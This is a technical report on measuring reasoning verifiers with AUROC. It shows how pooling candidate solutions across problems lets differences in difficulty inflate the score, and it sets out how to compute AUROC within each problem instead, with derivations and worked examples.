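# Pooled and within-problem AUROC for verifiers of AI reasoning

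## What reasoning verifiers do and what AUROC measures

A language model can reach different answers by different routes when it runs more than once on the same mathematics, science or coding problem. This happens because it writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, drawing each at random from a probability distribution. Developers use this variation by running the model several times on one problem and then deciding which result to trust. A verifier is anything that gives a candidate solution a score meant to track correctness. Researchers often summarise a verifier's quality in one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which psychologists and radiologists used long before anyone applied it to language models.

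### Candidates, labels and solve rates

Repeated sampling helps because a model often solves a problem on some runs and fails on others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that, on four high-school mathematics competitions, a single attempt by OpenAI's o3-mini was right 41.0% of the time, but at least one of eight attempts was right on 70.3% of the problems. The gap persists with newer systems. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks. Their own system, which uses a verifier to pick one attempt per task, scored 86.5%.

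Training also relies on repeated sampling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization, a standard method in which the model produces a group of solutions to each problem and the algorithm reinforces those whose reward is above the group's mean.

To test a verifier, researchers first need to know which candidates are correct. For code, they compile the program and run a suite of tests. For mathematics, they compare the final answer with a reference answer. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, extract the answer with rules specific to each dataset, normalise formatting and equivalent expressions (so that 1/2 matches 0.5), and give ambiguous cases to a language model along with the reference answer. Wang and colleagues count a solution that exceeds the length limit as incorrect. They also discard unsolvable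 problems and problems with uncheckable answers, which cuts their set from 94,000 problems to 50,000. These labels cover only the end result, so a candidate that reaches the right answer through a faulty argument, or through a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question, still counts as correct.

The solve rate is the probability p that a given model's sampled solution to a given problem is correct. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the pass rate and estimates it as the fraction of 64 samples that are correct. The standard error of such an estimate from k samples is √(p(1−p)/k), which is at most about 0.06 with 64 samples but can reach 0.25 with four. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) notes that a model with a true solve rate of 0.5 will succeed on at least three of four attempts 31% of the time.

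Intermediate solve rates are still common. Bulut took 148 cases in which a small model had succeeded on one to three of four attempts and extended each to eight attempts. Of these, 55 ended with three to five successes, so there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether the model can solve those problems.

A solve rate depends on the model, the problem, and how long the model may write. Excluding problems that the models solved almost at once, Bulut found that the share Ministral-3, a three-billion-parameter model, could solve from scratch rose from 0% to 79% as the token limit increased from 1,024 to 8,192. For Gemma-4 E4B, another small model, the share stayed at 10–12%. In what follows, "difficulty" therefore means a low solve rate for the model in question, and a problem that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

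### Kinds of verifier

An outcome reward model is trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, and it gives a finished solution a single score. A process reward model scores each intermediate step. Its training labels take a lot of work to produce. Developers get them from human annotators, from a second language model, or by completing the solution several times from each step and counting how many completions are correct. A value model estimates, at any point in an unfinished solution, the probability that a particular model will finish it correctly. Before the first token, that probability is the model's solve rate on the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million solutions. They labelled every token with the solution's final outcome, so they didn't have to define a "step".

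A model judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade a candidate. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) separates discriminative verifiers, which return a number, from generative ones, which return a written judgment. The judges in *Variation in Verification* are generative and write out their reasoning before ending with "Correct" or "Incorrect". Other judges give a score on a scale, such as 1 to 20.

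A hidden-state probe is a small network that scores a candidate from the vectors of internal activations the model computes while writing it, without reading the text. Li and Zhu's probe has about two million parameters and uses the activations at the boundaries between reasoning steps. Since the model has already computed these activations, checking a candidate takes very little extra computation. Probes usually score each candidate in isolation, but the verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) takes the activations of all the candidates for a problem together, so each candidate's score depends on the others.

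Confidence measures need no extra network. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token-level measure summarises how concentrated that distribution is, and its values are averaged over the solution. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare four such measures in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. The simplest is the logarithm of the top token's probability. Another, self-certainty, takes the K most likely tokens, with probabilities p₀ to p_{K−1}, and computes −(1/K) Σ log pⱼ, which grows as the tokens ranked below the first become less probable. The average partly reflects the form of the text. In all five models they examined, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher mean certainty than word-like tokens.

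A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with three models and found that stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. Confidence was also concentrated near the top of the scale among wrong answers. The developer can instead use the fraction of samples that agree on an answer.

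These scores have different scales, such as log-probabilities, marks out of 20 and shares of votes. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because, although stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement comes in coarse steps, both may still rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

### Two definitions of AUROC

Suppose a developer accepts every candidate whose score reaches some threshold. The true positive rate is the fraction of correct candidates that pass, and the false positive rate is the fraction of incorrect candidates that pass. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, from 0 when no candidate passes to 1 when every candidate does. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it. A perfect verifier has an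 AUROC of 1 because it scores every correct candidate above every incorrect one. A score unrelated to correctness has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

The same number has a second meaning that does not involve thresholds. Take one correct and one incorrect candidate at random, a discordant pair, and write S⁺ and S⁻ for their scores. Then

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

AUROC is the probability that, in a random pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, the correct one scores higher, with half credit for a tie. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area under the curve equals this probability, building on earlier work in signal detection. On a finite sample, AUROC is the average over all such pairs, with each pair counting as 1 if the correct candidate scores higher, ½ if the two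 tie, and 0 otherwise.

As an example of both definitions, a model writes five solutions to one problem. Two are correct, and a verifier scores all five.

| Candidate | Score | Label | True positive rate with the threshold at this score | False positive rate at the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | correct | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | incorrect | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.60 | correct | 1 | 2/3 |
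| D | 0.60 | incorrect | 1 | 2/3 |
| E | 0.30 | incorrect | 1 | 1 |

Two correct and three incorrect candidates make six discordant pairs. A outscores B, D and E, which adds 3 points. C scores below B, ties with D and outscores E, which adds 1½. The total is 4½ out of 6, so AUROC is 0.75.

The area under the curve is also 0.75. The curve rises from the origin to a true positive rate of 1/2, runs flat until the false positive rate is 1/3, slopes up to 1 as the false positive rate goes from 1/3 to 2/3, and then runs flat to the right-hand edge. The three strips under it have areas of 1/6, 1/4 and 1/3. The sloping piece comes from the tie between C and D. Both pass the threshold together, and the straight line between the two points includes half of that pair's area.

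Hanley and McNeil give a larger example, in which one radiologist rated brain scans from 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans form 2,958 pairs, and the total score was 2,642 points, which gives an area of 0.893. Because the scale had only five ratings, about a tenth of the pairs were ties.

Several kinds of verifier score produce many ties. Kwok and colleagues found that an ordinary model judge gave both attempts the same mark in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. They replaced the single mark with an average over possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. As they widened the scale from one scoring token to 20, the judge's accuracy on pairs of attempts at the same task rose from 73.1% to 77.5%.

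A judge that answers only "Correct" or "Incorrect" gives only two possible scores, so its ROC curve has one point between the two corners. With half credit for ties, its AUROC is the average of the fraction of correct candidates it accepts and the fraction of incorrect candidates it rejects. *Variation in Verification* reports this average as balanced accuracy.

Some published definitions leave out the tie term. This is harmless for scores with many decimal places, but it produces a badly wrong AUROC for a verifier that gives every candidate the same score. Without half credit for ties, that verifier's AUROC would be 0, the value for a verifier that ranks every pair backwards, instead of 0.5, the correct value for one that provides no ranking.

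### Ranking, calibration and the choice of pairs

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving or squaring every score in the table leaves it at 0.75. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) makes the same point about temperature scaling, a common way of softening a model's probabilities after training. AUROC also ignores the share of candidates that are correct. Replacing each incorrect candidate in the table with ten copies gives 60 discordant pairs earning 45 points, so AUROC is still 0.75. But for a developer who accepts every solution scoring 0.6 or more, the copying changes the number of accepted solutions that are correct from two of four to two of 22.

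Calibration is a separate property. A verifier is calibrated if about 70% of the candidates it scores at 0.7 are correct, and the same holds for every other score. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts candidates into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and actual accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to overall accuracy (0.4 for every candidate in the table) has zero calibration error, even though it does not separate right answers from wrong ones. When they trained a model with a reward for calibrated confidence, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not improve. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats calibration as the more useful property in deployment, which is fair when someone will read the score as a probability, but less so when the score is only used to rank candidates.

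All six pairs in the worked example came from a single problem, but test sets contain many problems. Adding a second problem with the same pattern of labels gives 24 discordant pairs, and in 12 of them the two candidates answer different problems. The definition "a random correct candidate and a random incorrect one" does not settle whether those 12 belong in the average, and practice varies. Li and Zhu compute AUROC separately among the candidates to each problem and then average the results, whereas the figures for the published probes that Bulut examined are due to comparisons across problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* treats the two comparisons as tests of different abilities: recognising which problems a model tends to get right, and recognising which of its solutions to one problem is right.

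## How pooling lets problem difficulty raise AUROC

A score that is identical for every candidate solution to a problem is useless for choosing among them, but it can still have a high AUROC when the calculation pools candidates from many problems. Zhou and colleagues give an example in their study of token-level certainty. A model writes ten solutions to each of two problems, and gets nine right on the easy problem and one right on the hard problem. Every solution to the easy problem scores 1, and every solution to the hard problem scores 0.

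### Counting the pairs

The ten correct and ten incorrect solutions form 100 discordant pairs. Nine of these pairs are within the easy problem (nine correct times one incorrect) and nine are within the hard one. The two scores tie in all 18 within-problem pairs, which count for half a point each, or 9 points in total.

The other 82 pairs compare solutions to different problems. In 81 of them, the correct solution answers the easy problem and the incorrect one answers the hard problem, so the correct solution scores higher. In the remaining pair, the correct solution answers the hard problem and scores lower. The total is 9 + 81 = 90 points out of 100, so pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though AUROC within each problem is 0.5.

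Changing the scores while keeping the labels shows how little the two numbers constrain each other.

| Scores on the easy problem | Scores on the hard problem | Points from 18 within-problem pairs | Points from 82 between-problem pairs | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1 | all 0 | 9 | 81 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| correct 1, incorrect 0.9 | correct 0.1, incorrect 0 | 18 | 81 | 0.99 | 1 |
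| correct 0.9, incorrect 1 | correct 0, incorrect 0.1 | 0 | 81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| correct 0.1, incorrect 0 | correct 1, incorrect 0.9 | 18 | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |

The scores in the third row rank every incorrect solution above every correct solution to the same problem, yet pooled AUROC is still 0.81. The scores in the fourth row rank the solutions to each problem perfectly, but pooled AUROC is only 0.19 because every solution to the hard problem scores above every solution to the easy one. Pooled AUROC can therefore understate or overstate how well a verifier ranks solutions to the same problem.

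### The weight on within-problem pairs

Bulut writes the general relationship as an identity. Let λ be the fraction of discordant pairs whose two candidates answer the same problem. AUROC is an average over pairs, so splitting the pairs into two groups gives

pooled = λ · within + (1 − λ) · between.

In the example, λ is 0.18, and 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.90. The identity is exact when the within-problem term weights every pair equally, so that problems with more discordant pairs count for more. The result can differ somewhat if the average weights every problem equally instead.

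The size of λ depends mainly on the number of problems. Suppose a test set has P problems with n candidates each, and a fraction pᵢ of the candidates to problem i are correct. Problem i then contains n²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) discordant pairs. The whole set contains (nPp̄) × (nP(1 − p̄)) of them, where p̄ is the mean of the pᵢ. Dividing the sum of the first quantity over all problems by the second cancels n. The mean of p² equals p̄² + Var(p), so the result simplifies to

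λ = (1/P) · (1 − Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))).

The expression in brackets lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when all problems have the same solve rate, and 0 when the model solves each problem either always or never. So λ is at most 1/P, and any spread in difficulty lowers it. In the two-problem example, Var(p) is 0.16 and p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.25, so λ is ½ × 0.36 = 0.18, which matches the count.

A more realistic case has 500 problems whose solve rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The variance is 1/12, the bracket is 2/3, and λ is about 0.0013, so roughly one discordant pair in 750 compares two solutions to the same problem. Sampling more candidates per problem barely changes this, because the numbers of within-problem and between-problem pairs both grow with the square of n.

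Zhou and colleagues measured the split on real solutions from five models to the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions (30 problems each) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). On average, 99.05% of the discordant pairs were between-problem. One of their certainty measures is the logit gap, the difference between the log-probabilities of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, averaged over the solution. Its AUROC was 0.583 on within-problem pairs and 0.801 on between-problem pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as on between-problem pairs.

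For one model, Gemma4-26B, the logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.763 but ranked same-problem pairs no better than chance (0.498). The different-problem value was higher than the same-problem value in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and certainty measure, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

### What a pooled value leaves open

Papers often report a pooled AUROC, here called A, along with enough detail about the test set to work out λ. The between-problem value is then unknown, but it has to lie between 0 and 1. Putting those two extremes into the identity and solving for the within-problem value gives

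max(0, (A − (1 − λ))/λ) ≤ within ≤ min(1, A/λ).

In the two-problem example, where A = 0.90 and λ = 0.18, these limits mean that the within-problem value must be at least 0.44. But the lower limit is above 0 only if λ is larger than 1 − A, and the upper limit is below 1 only if λ is larger than A. When λ ≤ min(A, 1 − A), the limits are 0 and 1, so they don't rule out any within-problem value.

Because λ is at most 1/P, this happens even with small test sets. A pooled AUROC of 0.90 rules out no within-problem AUROC if the test has at least 10 problems. The same is true of 0.95 with at least 20 problems and 0.99 with at least 100. With 500 problems whose difficulty is uniformly distributed, the pooled AUROC would have to exceed 0.9987 to rule out a verifier that ranks every same-problem pair backwards.

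These limits treat the within-problem and between-problem values as free to vary separately. Both come from the same scores, so some combinations are impossible, but pooled AUROC can still be nearly the same whether within-problem AUROC is 0 or 1. In the first three rows of the table, between-problem pairs contribute the same 81 points, while the within-problem values are 0.5, 1 and 0. The same construction works on any test set. If all candidates for a problem share one score, and that score is different for each problem, then moving the correct candidates up or down by an amount too small to change the order of the problems makes within-problem AUROC 1 or 0. Pooled AUROC differs by λ between these two cases. For the 500 problems that is 0.0013, which is too small to detect given the sampling error in almost any evaluation.

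*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) derives the bounds, and the condition under which they exclude nothing, for a different mixture. It considers tasks in which a solution succeeds only if it meets two requirements, and a verifier meant to check one of them. Some incorrect solutions violate the requirement the verifier checks, and the rest violate only the other one. The verifier's AUROC against overall success is a weighted average over these two groups. This report replaces the two kinds of failure with separate problems, an extension the paper does not make.

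One of their experiments shows how much the weights alone can change the total. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they used a verifier that checked whether a solution presented its answer in the required box. Further training taught the model the format, and the share of failures with a properly boxed answer rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The verifier's AUROC against overall success fell from 0.919 to 0.506, although its AUROC on correct solutions against unboxed failures, the comparison it was built for, hardly changed (0.997 before training and 0.995 after).

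### How high difficulty alone can score

A problem-only predictor gives every candidate for the same problem the same score, so all its within-problem pairs are ties and its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. Its pooled AUROC depends on how well it orders the problems, and is highest when each candidate's score is its problem's solve rate.

Suppose two problems have solve rates h and l, with h > l. A discordant pair between them has a correct candidate from one problem and an incorrect candidate from the other. Pairs whose correct candidate answers the easier problem occur in proportion to h(1 − l), and pairs whose correct candidate answers the harder one occur in proportion to l(1 − h). Scoring the easier problem higher wins the first kind and loses the second, so the surplus of wins over losses is proportional to h(1 − l) − l(1 − h) = h − l. This is positive, so no other order of the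 two problems does better. Ranking by solve rate puts every pair of problems in its best order at once. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves that, for any finite test set, scoring each group of examples by its observed share of positives gives the highest AUROC that a group-only score can reach.

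Averaging over all pairs of problems turns this into a formula. Let p and p′ be the solve rates of two problems drawn independently. The surplus averages E|p − p′|, and wins and losses together average 2p̄(1 − p̄). AUROC is one half plus half the ratio of surplus to total, so

ceiling = 1/2 + E|p − p′| / (4p̄(1 − p̄)).

In the two-problem example, the two draws land on different problems half the time. The average gap is therefore 0.4, and the ceiling is 0.90, which equals the AUROC of the score of ones and zeros. Medical statisticians use a related quantity, the Gini index, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1. *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models* (2014) interprets it, for a well-calibrated model, as the variation in predicted probability between subjects.

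How high the ceiling is depends on how widely the solve rates are spread.

| Solve rates of the problems | Average gap E\|p − p′\| | Highest pooled AUROC of a problem-only predictor | λ with 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal to 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0020 |
| uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 5/6 ≈ 0.833 | 0.0013 |
| arcsine distribution | 4/π² ≈ 0.405 | 0.905 | 0.0010 |
| half always solved, half never | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

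The arcsine distribution is U-shaped, with density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), and puts about two in five problems within 0.1 of 0 or 1. A benchmark is closer to this distribution than to the uniform one when the model almost always solves many of the problems and almost never solves many others. Down the table, λ falls as the ceiling rises. A wider spread of difficulty gives a problem-only predictor more information for ranking responses and also reduces the weight of the pairs on which it fails.

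The same limit on AUROC applies when medical researchers predict who will fall ill. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people, gave each a risk between 0% and 100%, and drew each outcome with that probability, so the risk scores were perfectly accurate. Their AUROC was 0.83 when the risks were uniformly distributed, in agreement with 5/6. It was 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve around 50%, and 0.93 when most were near 0% or 100%. Halving the uniformly distributed risks, so that they ran from 0% to 50%, reduced the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.72.

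These patients have one outcome each, and van Dalen concludes that a modest AUROC does not show a risk score to be inaccurate. By the same arithmetic, a verifier can have a high AUROC without distinguishing correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem, if the problems vary enough in difficulty.

The choice of problems can therefore raise pooled AUROC without any change to the verifier. If a set of problems has uniformly distributed solve rates, doubling its size by adding equal numbers of problems that the model always solves and problems that it never solves raises the average gap from 1/3 to 11/24 and the ceiling from 0.83 to 0.96. The added problems contain no within-problem pairs. Such problems are common. Of the 1,290 combinations of model and problem that Zhou and colleagues tested, 425 had only correct or only incorrect solutions.

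### Scores above and below the ceiling

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compute the ceiling to test whether a verifier uses all of its input. Their verifiers check a statement about a patient, such as "cardiomegaly is absent", against both the patient's radiology report and a cited reference text. The label depends on both, but many statements have a citation that does not support them, so a verifier can often predict the label without the report. A simple baseline that scored only the words of the statement and citation reached an AUROC of 0.966 on one hospital's test set. Five language models tested without further training and seven published verifiers all scored lower. On comparisons between examples with the same statement and citation but different reports, the baseline's accuracy was exactly 0.5. The report corresponds to the candidate solution in mathematics.

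A verifier whose AUROC exceeds the ceiling must be using the missing part of the input, but a verifier that scores below the ceiling may also be using it. In a version of the experiment with recipes and food allergens, a trained verifier reached 0.934, below the 0.968 attainable without reading the recipe. Yet it ranked 79% of pairs correctly when only the recipe differed, so it was using the recipe.

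For verifiers of reasoning, the corresponding test compares pooled AUROC with the ceiling computed from solve rates. A value above the ceiling proves that the score depends on the candidate, but it does not prove that the score ranks solutions to the same problem better than chance. Suppose two problems each have one correct and two incorrect solutions. On the first, the correct solution scores 5 and the incorrect ones score 1 and 9. On the second, the correct solution scores 3 and the incorrect ones score 2 and 4. AUROC within each problem is 0.5, and because the solve rates are equal, the ceiling is also 0.5. Yet the correct solution scores higher in five of the eight discordant pairs, so pooled AUROC is 0.625. Real scores are unlikely to have this pattern, but because it is possible, within-problem AUROC still has to be measured directly.

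### Two verifiers compared

Between-problem pairs test error detection as well as sensitivity to difficulty. Each pair contains a correct solution and an incorrect one, so a verifier that detects errors in the solutions will gain points on these pairs. Comparing two idealised verifiers on a large set of problems with uniform solve rates illustrates this.

Verifier A returns the problem's solve rate and ignores the candidate. Its pooled AUROC is 0.83 and its within-problem AUROC is 0.5.

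Verifier B ignores difficulty. Its scores follow one bell curve for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones, and neither curve changes from problem to problem. If the curves have equal widths and their centres are 0.74 standard deviations apart, a correct solution outscores an incorrect one 70% of the time. This holds whether or not the two solutions answer the same problem, so B's AUROC is 0.70 within problems, between problems and pooled.

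A developer who compares the pooled values will choose A by a wide margin, although choosing among the solutions to one problem with A is no better than choosing at random. Cieślak and Łubiński derive a threshold for this kind of reversal. Applied to problems, it says that the verifier that is worse within problems wins on pooled AUROC once the share of between-problem pairs exceeds

(gap within) / (gap within + gap between),

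where each gap is the size of the difference between the two verifiers. B leads by 0.20 within problems and A leads by 0.133 between them, so the threshold is 0.6. Real test sets are far beyond it, since at least 1 − 1/P of their discordant pairs are between-problem. Adding always-solved and never-solved problems, as in the earlier example, would widen A's lead further. A would rise to 0.96 while B stayed at 0.70.

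A third verifier could combine the two signals, ideally by multiplying a problem's odds of success by the evidence from B's score. Compared with A, adding B's ability to recognise correct solutions raises the within-problem AUROC from 0.50 to 0.70, but the pooled AUROC only from 0.83 to about 0.865. Someone who saw only the pooled values in a table of results might well dismiss the improvement as minor.

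The between-problem AUROC does not measure how well a verifier recognises difficulty, since B has no information about difficulty and still scores 0.70. Zhou and colleagues measure that separately, by taking two problems on which a model's accuracy differs and checking whether the one with the higher accuracy also has the higher average score. A is still useful when the decision is about problems rather than the candidates to one problem, because it has the best possible information about which problems the model will solve.

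### Ceilings measured on real solutions

The true solve rates of real problems are unknown, but other attempts at the same problem give an estimate. Bulut scores each solution by the fraction of the model's other attempts at that problem that are correct. The calculation doesn't use the text of the problem or the solution. It also excludes the solution's own label, which would reveal whether the solution is correct.

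| Solutions | Other attempts per problem | Pooled AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192,315 by DeepSeek-R1 on 91,573 mathematics problems | one, for 92% of problems | 0.873 | 0.870–0.876 |
| 16,384 by Llama-3.3-70B on 64 GPQA-Diamond questions | 255 | 0.917 | 0.875–0.938 |
| 1,024 by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 128 MATH problems | 255 | 0.981 | 0.955–0.991 |

The last row evaluates eight solutions per problem, but takes each estimated solve rate from the full set of 256. Bulut compares these figures with published probes of hidden activations, whose reported AUROCs for predicting correctness run from 0.79 to 0.95. All three figures lie within that range or above it, so AUROCs this high could arise without any information about the individual solution. This does not prove that the published probes detect only difficulty, and Bulut does not claim to overturn any particular result.

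The 0.873 in the first row is high for a score that mostly comes from a single other attempt and is therefore usually just 0 or 1. If attempts are independent given the problem, the expected AUROC of such a score on a large set is ½(1 + ρ), where ρ is Var(p)/(p̄(1 − p̄)), the same ratio that appears in the formula for λ. If solve rates were uniformly distributed, ρ would be 1/3, and a single other attempt would give an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.83 for exact solve rates. Reaching 0.873 with a single other attempt requires a ρ of about 0.75, so DeepSeek-R1 must have solved most of these problems either nearly every time or hardly ever. Bulut expects 0.873 to be an underestimate because the dataset's creators had filtered the problems in a way that narrowed the range of difficulty.

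The GPQA result shows that difficulty is just as informative outside mathematics. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of them right by guessing. If the guesses are independent and uniform, they add noise to the labels and make the score less predictive. The 0.981 on MATH is extreme because the model solved nearly everything. In the full set of samples, 22 of the 128 problems account for 94% of the failures, so knowing which problem a solution answers is almost enough to know whether it is correct.

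A leave-one-out score varies slightly among the candidate solutions to one problem, so it is not quite a problem-only predictor. If c of k candidates are correct, each correct one has c − 1 correct solutions among the others and scores (c − 1)/(k − 1), while each incorrect one has c and scores c/(k − 1). Within a problem, every incorrect candidate therefore ranks above every correct one, and the AUROC is 0. On the easy problem in the opening example, the nine correct solutions would score 8/9 and the incorrect one would score 1. Pooled AUROC over the two problems would be 0.81, as in the third row of the first table, compared with 0.90 for a problem-only score.

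This reversal comes from how the score is calculated, not from the solutions. In a large test set it barely lowers the pooled AUROC, because within-problem pairs carry so little weight. But it means that a verifier with no information about the candidate should be compared with a within-problem AUROC of 0.5, rather than the score's own value of 0.

### One attempt per problem

Many evaluations sample each problem only once. Every observed pᵢ is then 0 or 1, so Var(p) equals p̄(1 − p̄) and λ is 0. If a model attempts 10,000 problems once each and solves half of them, the test contains 25 million discordant pairs, none of which compares two solutions to the same problem. The within-problem AUROC is undefined, and adding more problems sampled once each does not change that. One probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a solution has a published AUROC of 0.84, measured on data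 of this form.

The observed data give no usable ceiling either. With only one candidate per problem, the observed share of correct candidates is the label itself, so the finite-sample calculation returns 1, and leave-one-out scoring has no other attempts to use.

One can still build a problem-only predictor from other information and test whether the verifier adds anything to it. Bulut ran such a test with two small models on MATH problems. The baseline used the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, five counts from the problem text (such as its length and the number of numerals) and which model was used. Its AUROC on held-out problems was 0.83. Adding fifteen summaries of the model's internal signals over the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85, but the test had only 33 solutions. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, which is compatible with either no useful signal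 or a fairly large one.

Even a clear gain would have been hard to interpret, because length and topic are crude indicators of difficulty and internal signals might improve on them just by measuring difficulty better. Bulut acknowledges that a probe of the model's activations before it writes anything would be a stronger baseline. A gain over that probe would be more convincing, though how much more would depend on how well the probe predicted the solve rate.

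With a second attempt at each problem, some problems will have one correct and one incorrect solution. The chance of this is 2p(1 − p) for a problem with solve rate p. If solve rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this happens for a third of the problems, so a set of 10,000 problems gives about 3,300 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

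## How to compute AUROC within each problem

Measuring within-problem AUROC takes several labelled candidates per problem and a few lines of arithmetic:

1. Sample the same number of candidates, k, for every problem, and label each one correct or incorrect.
2. Score the candidates with a verifier whose training data contained none of these problems.
3. Set aside the problems whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect, and record how many there are.
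4. Compute AUROC separately on each remaining (mixed) problem, with half credit for ties.
5. Average these values over the problems.
6. Repeat the average on random resamples of the problems to get a confidence interval.

Step 4 does not require listing the pairs. Rank the problem's candidates from the lowest score to the highest, giving tied candidates their average rank, and add up the ranks of the c correct ones to get R⁺. Then

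AUROC = (R⁺ − c(c + 1)/2) / (c(k − c)).

In the five-candidate example from the first section, the correct candidates have ranks 5 and 2.5, so AUROC is (7.5 − 3)/6 = 0.75, as before.

### Two ways to average

Zhou and colleagues give every mixed problem the same weight. If there are M mixed problems and problem i has an AUROC of Aᵢ, the result is

average by problem = (1/M) Σ Aᵢ.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give every pair the same weight instead. Their measure, Within-Question Discrimination, is the fraction of all within-problem pairs in which the correct response has the higher confidence. A problem with cᵢ correct candidates out of k has cᵢ(k − cᵢ) such pairs, so

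average by pair = Σ cᵢ(k − cᵢ)Aᵢ / Σ cᵢ(k − cᵢ).

The two can differ noticeably. Suppose a test has two problems with ten candidates each.

| | Correct candidates | Pairs | AUROC | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1 of 10 | 9 | 1.0 | 9 |
| Problem 2 | 5 of 10 | 25 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Average by problem | | | 0.80 | |
| Average by pair | | 34 | 0.71 | 24 |

Weighting each problem by its number of correct-incorrect pairs favours problems that the model solves about half the time. With 64 candidates, a problem with 32 correct has 1,024 pairs and a problem with one correct has 63, so the first counts about 16 times as much.

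The choice of weights also affects results on real data. For the logit gap, the certainty measure discussed in the previous section, Zhou and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.615 when weighting by problem and 0.583 when weighting by pair. For Gemma4-26B, the two values are 0.568 and 0.498, so the measure looks slightly useful for that model if weighted by problem and no better than chance if weighted by pair.

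Averaging by problem suits a developer who will pick one candidate per problem, because it counts each problem once. Averaging by pair gives the value that fits the λ identity exactly. Bulut instead weights each problem by its number of incorrect candidates, and also reports the pair-weighted result. He chose the main weighting before computing any results, which is a sensible precaution because the choice can change whether a verifier scores above chance.

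Papers also differ on ties. Zhou and colleagues give half credit. The formula of Taubenfeld and colleagues uses a strict "greater than" sign, so a tie gets no credit, but their reported numbers suggest that they did something else in practice. One of their confidence scores is either 0 or 1, which must produce many ties, and its reported value is 52.2%. Under the strict formula, this would mean that the model gave the correct response a 1 and the incorrect response a 0 in more than half of all pairs. That seems unlikely, since this score was the least useful of the four they tested. Half credit for ties, or leaving tied pairs out, would explain the number better. Adding half credit would make the formula better suited to coarse scores.

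### A companion measure for ranking problems

Within-problem AUROC leaves out whether a verifier can tell which problems the model tends to solve. For that, Zhou and colleagues use a concordance index, or C-index. They take the mean score S̄ of each problem's candidates and the fraction r̂ that are correct. Over all pairs of problems q and q′ with different fractions correct,

C = Pr(S̄_q > S̄_q′ | r̂_q > r̂_q′) + ½ Pr(S̄_q = S̄_q′ | r̂_q > r̂_q′).

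A value of 1 means problems with higher solve rates always have higher mean scores, and 0.5 is what chance would give. This measure differs from between-problem AUROC, which compares individual candidates' scores.

A verifier can have a high C-index without recognising difficulty directly. Verifier B in the previous section had no information about difficulty, but it scored correct candidates higher on average, so problems with more correct candidates have higher mean scores. If solve rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, B's C-index is about 0.72 with eight candidates per problem and about 0.94 with 512, the number Zhou and colleagues sampled. The only difference is the amount of noise in the mean scores. C-indices from studies with different numbers of candidates are therefore hard to compare. Averaging the scores of incorrect candidates only is one way to isolate the recognition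 of difficulty, and it would give B a C-index of 0.5.

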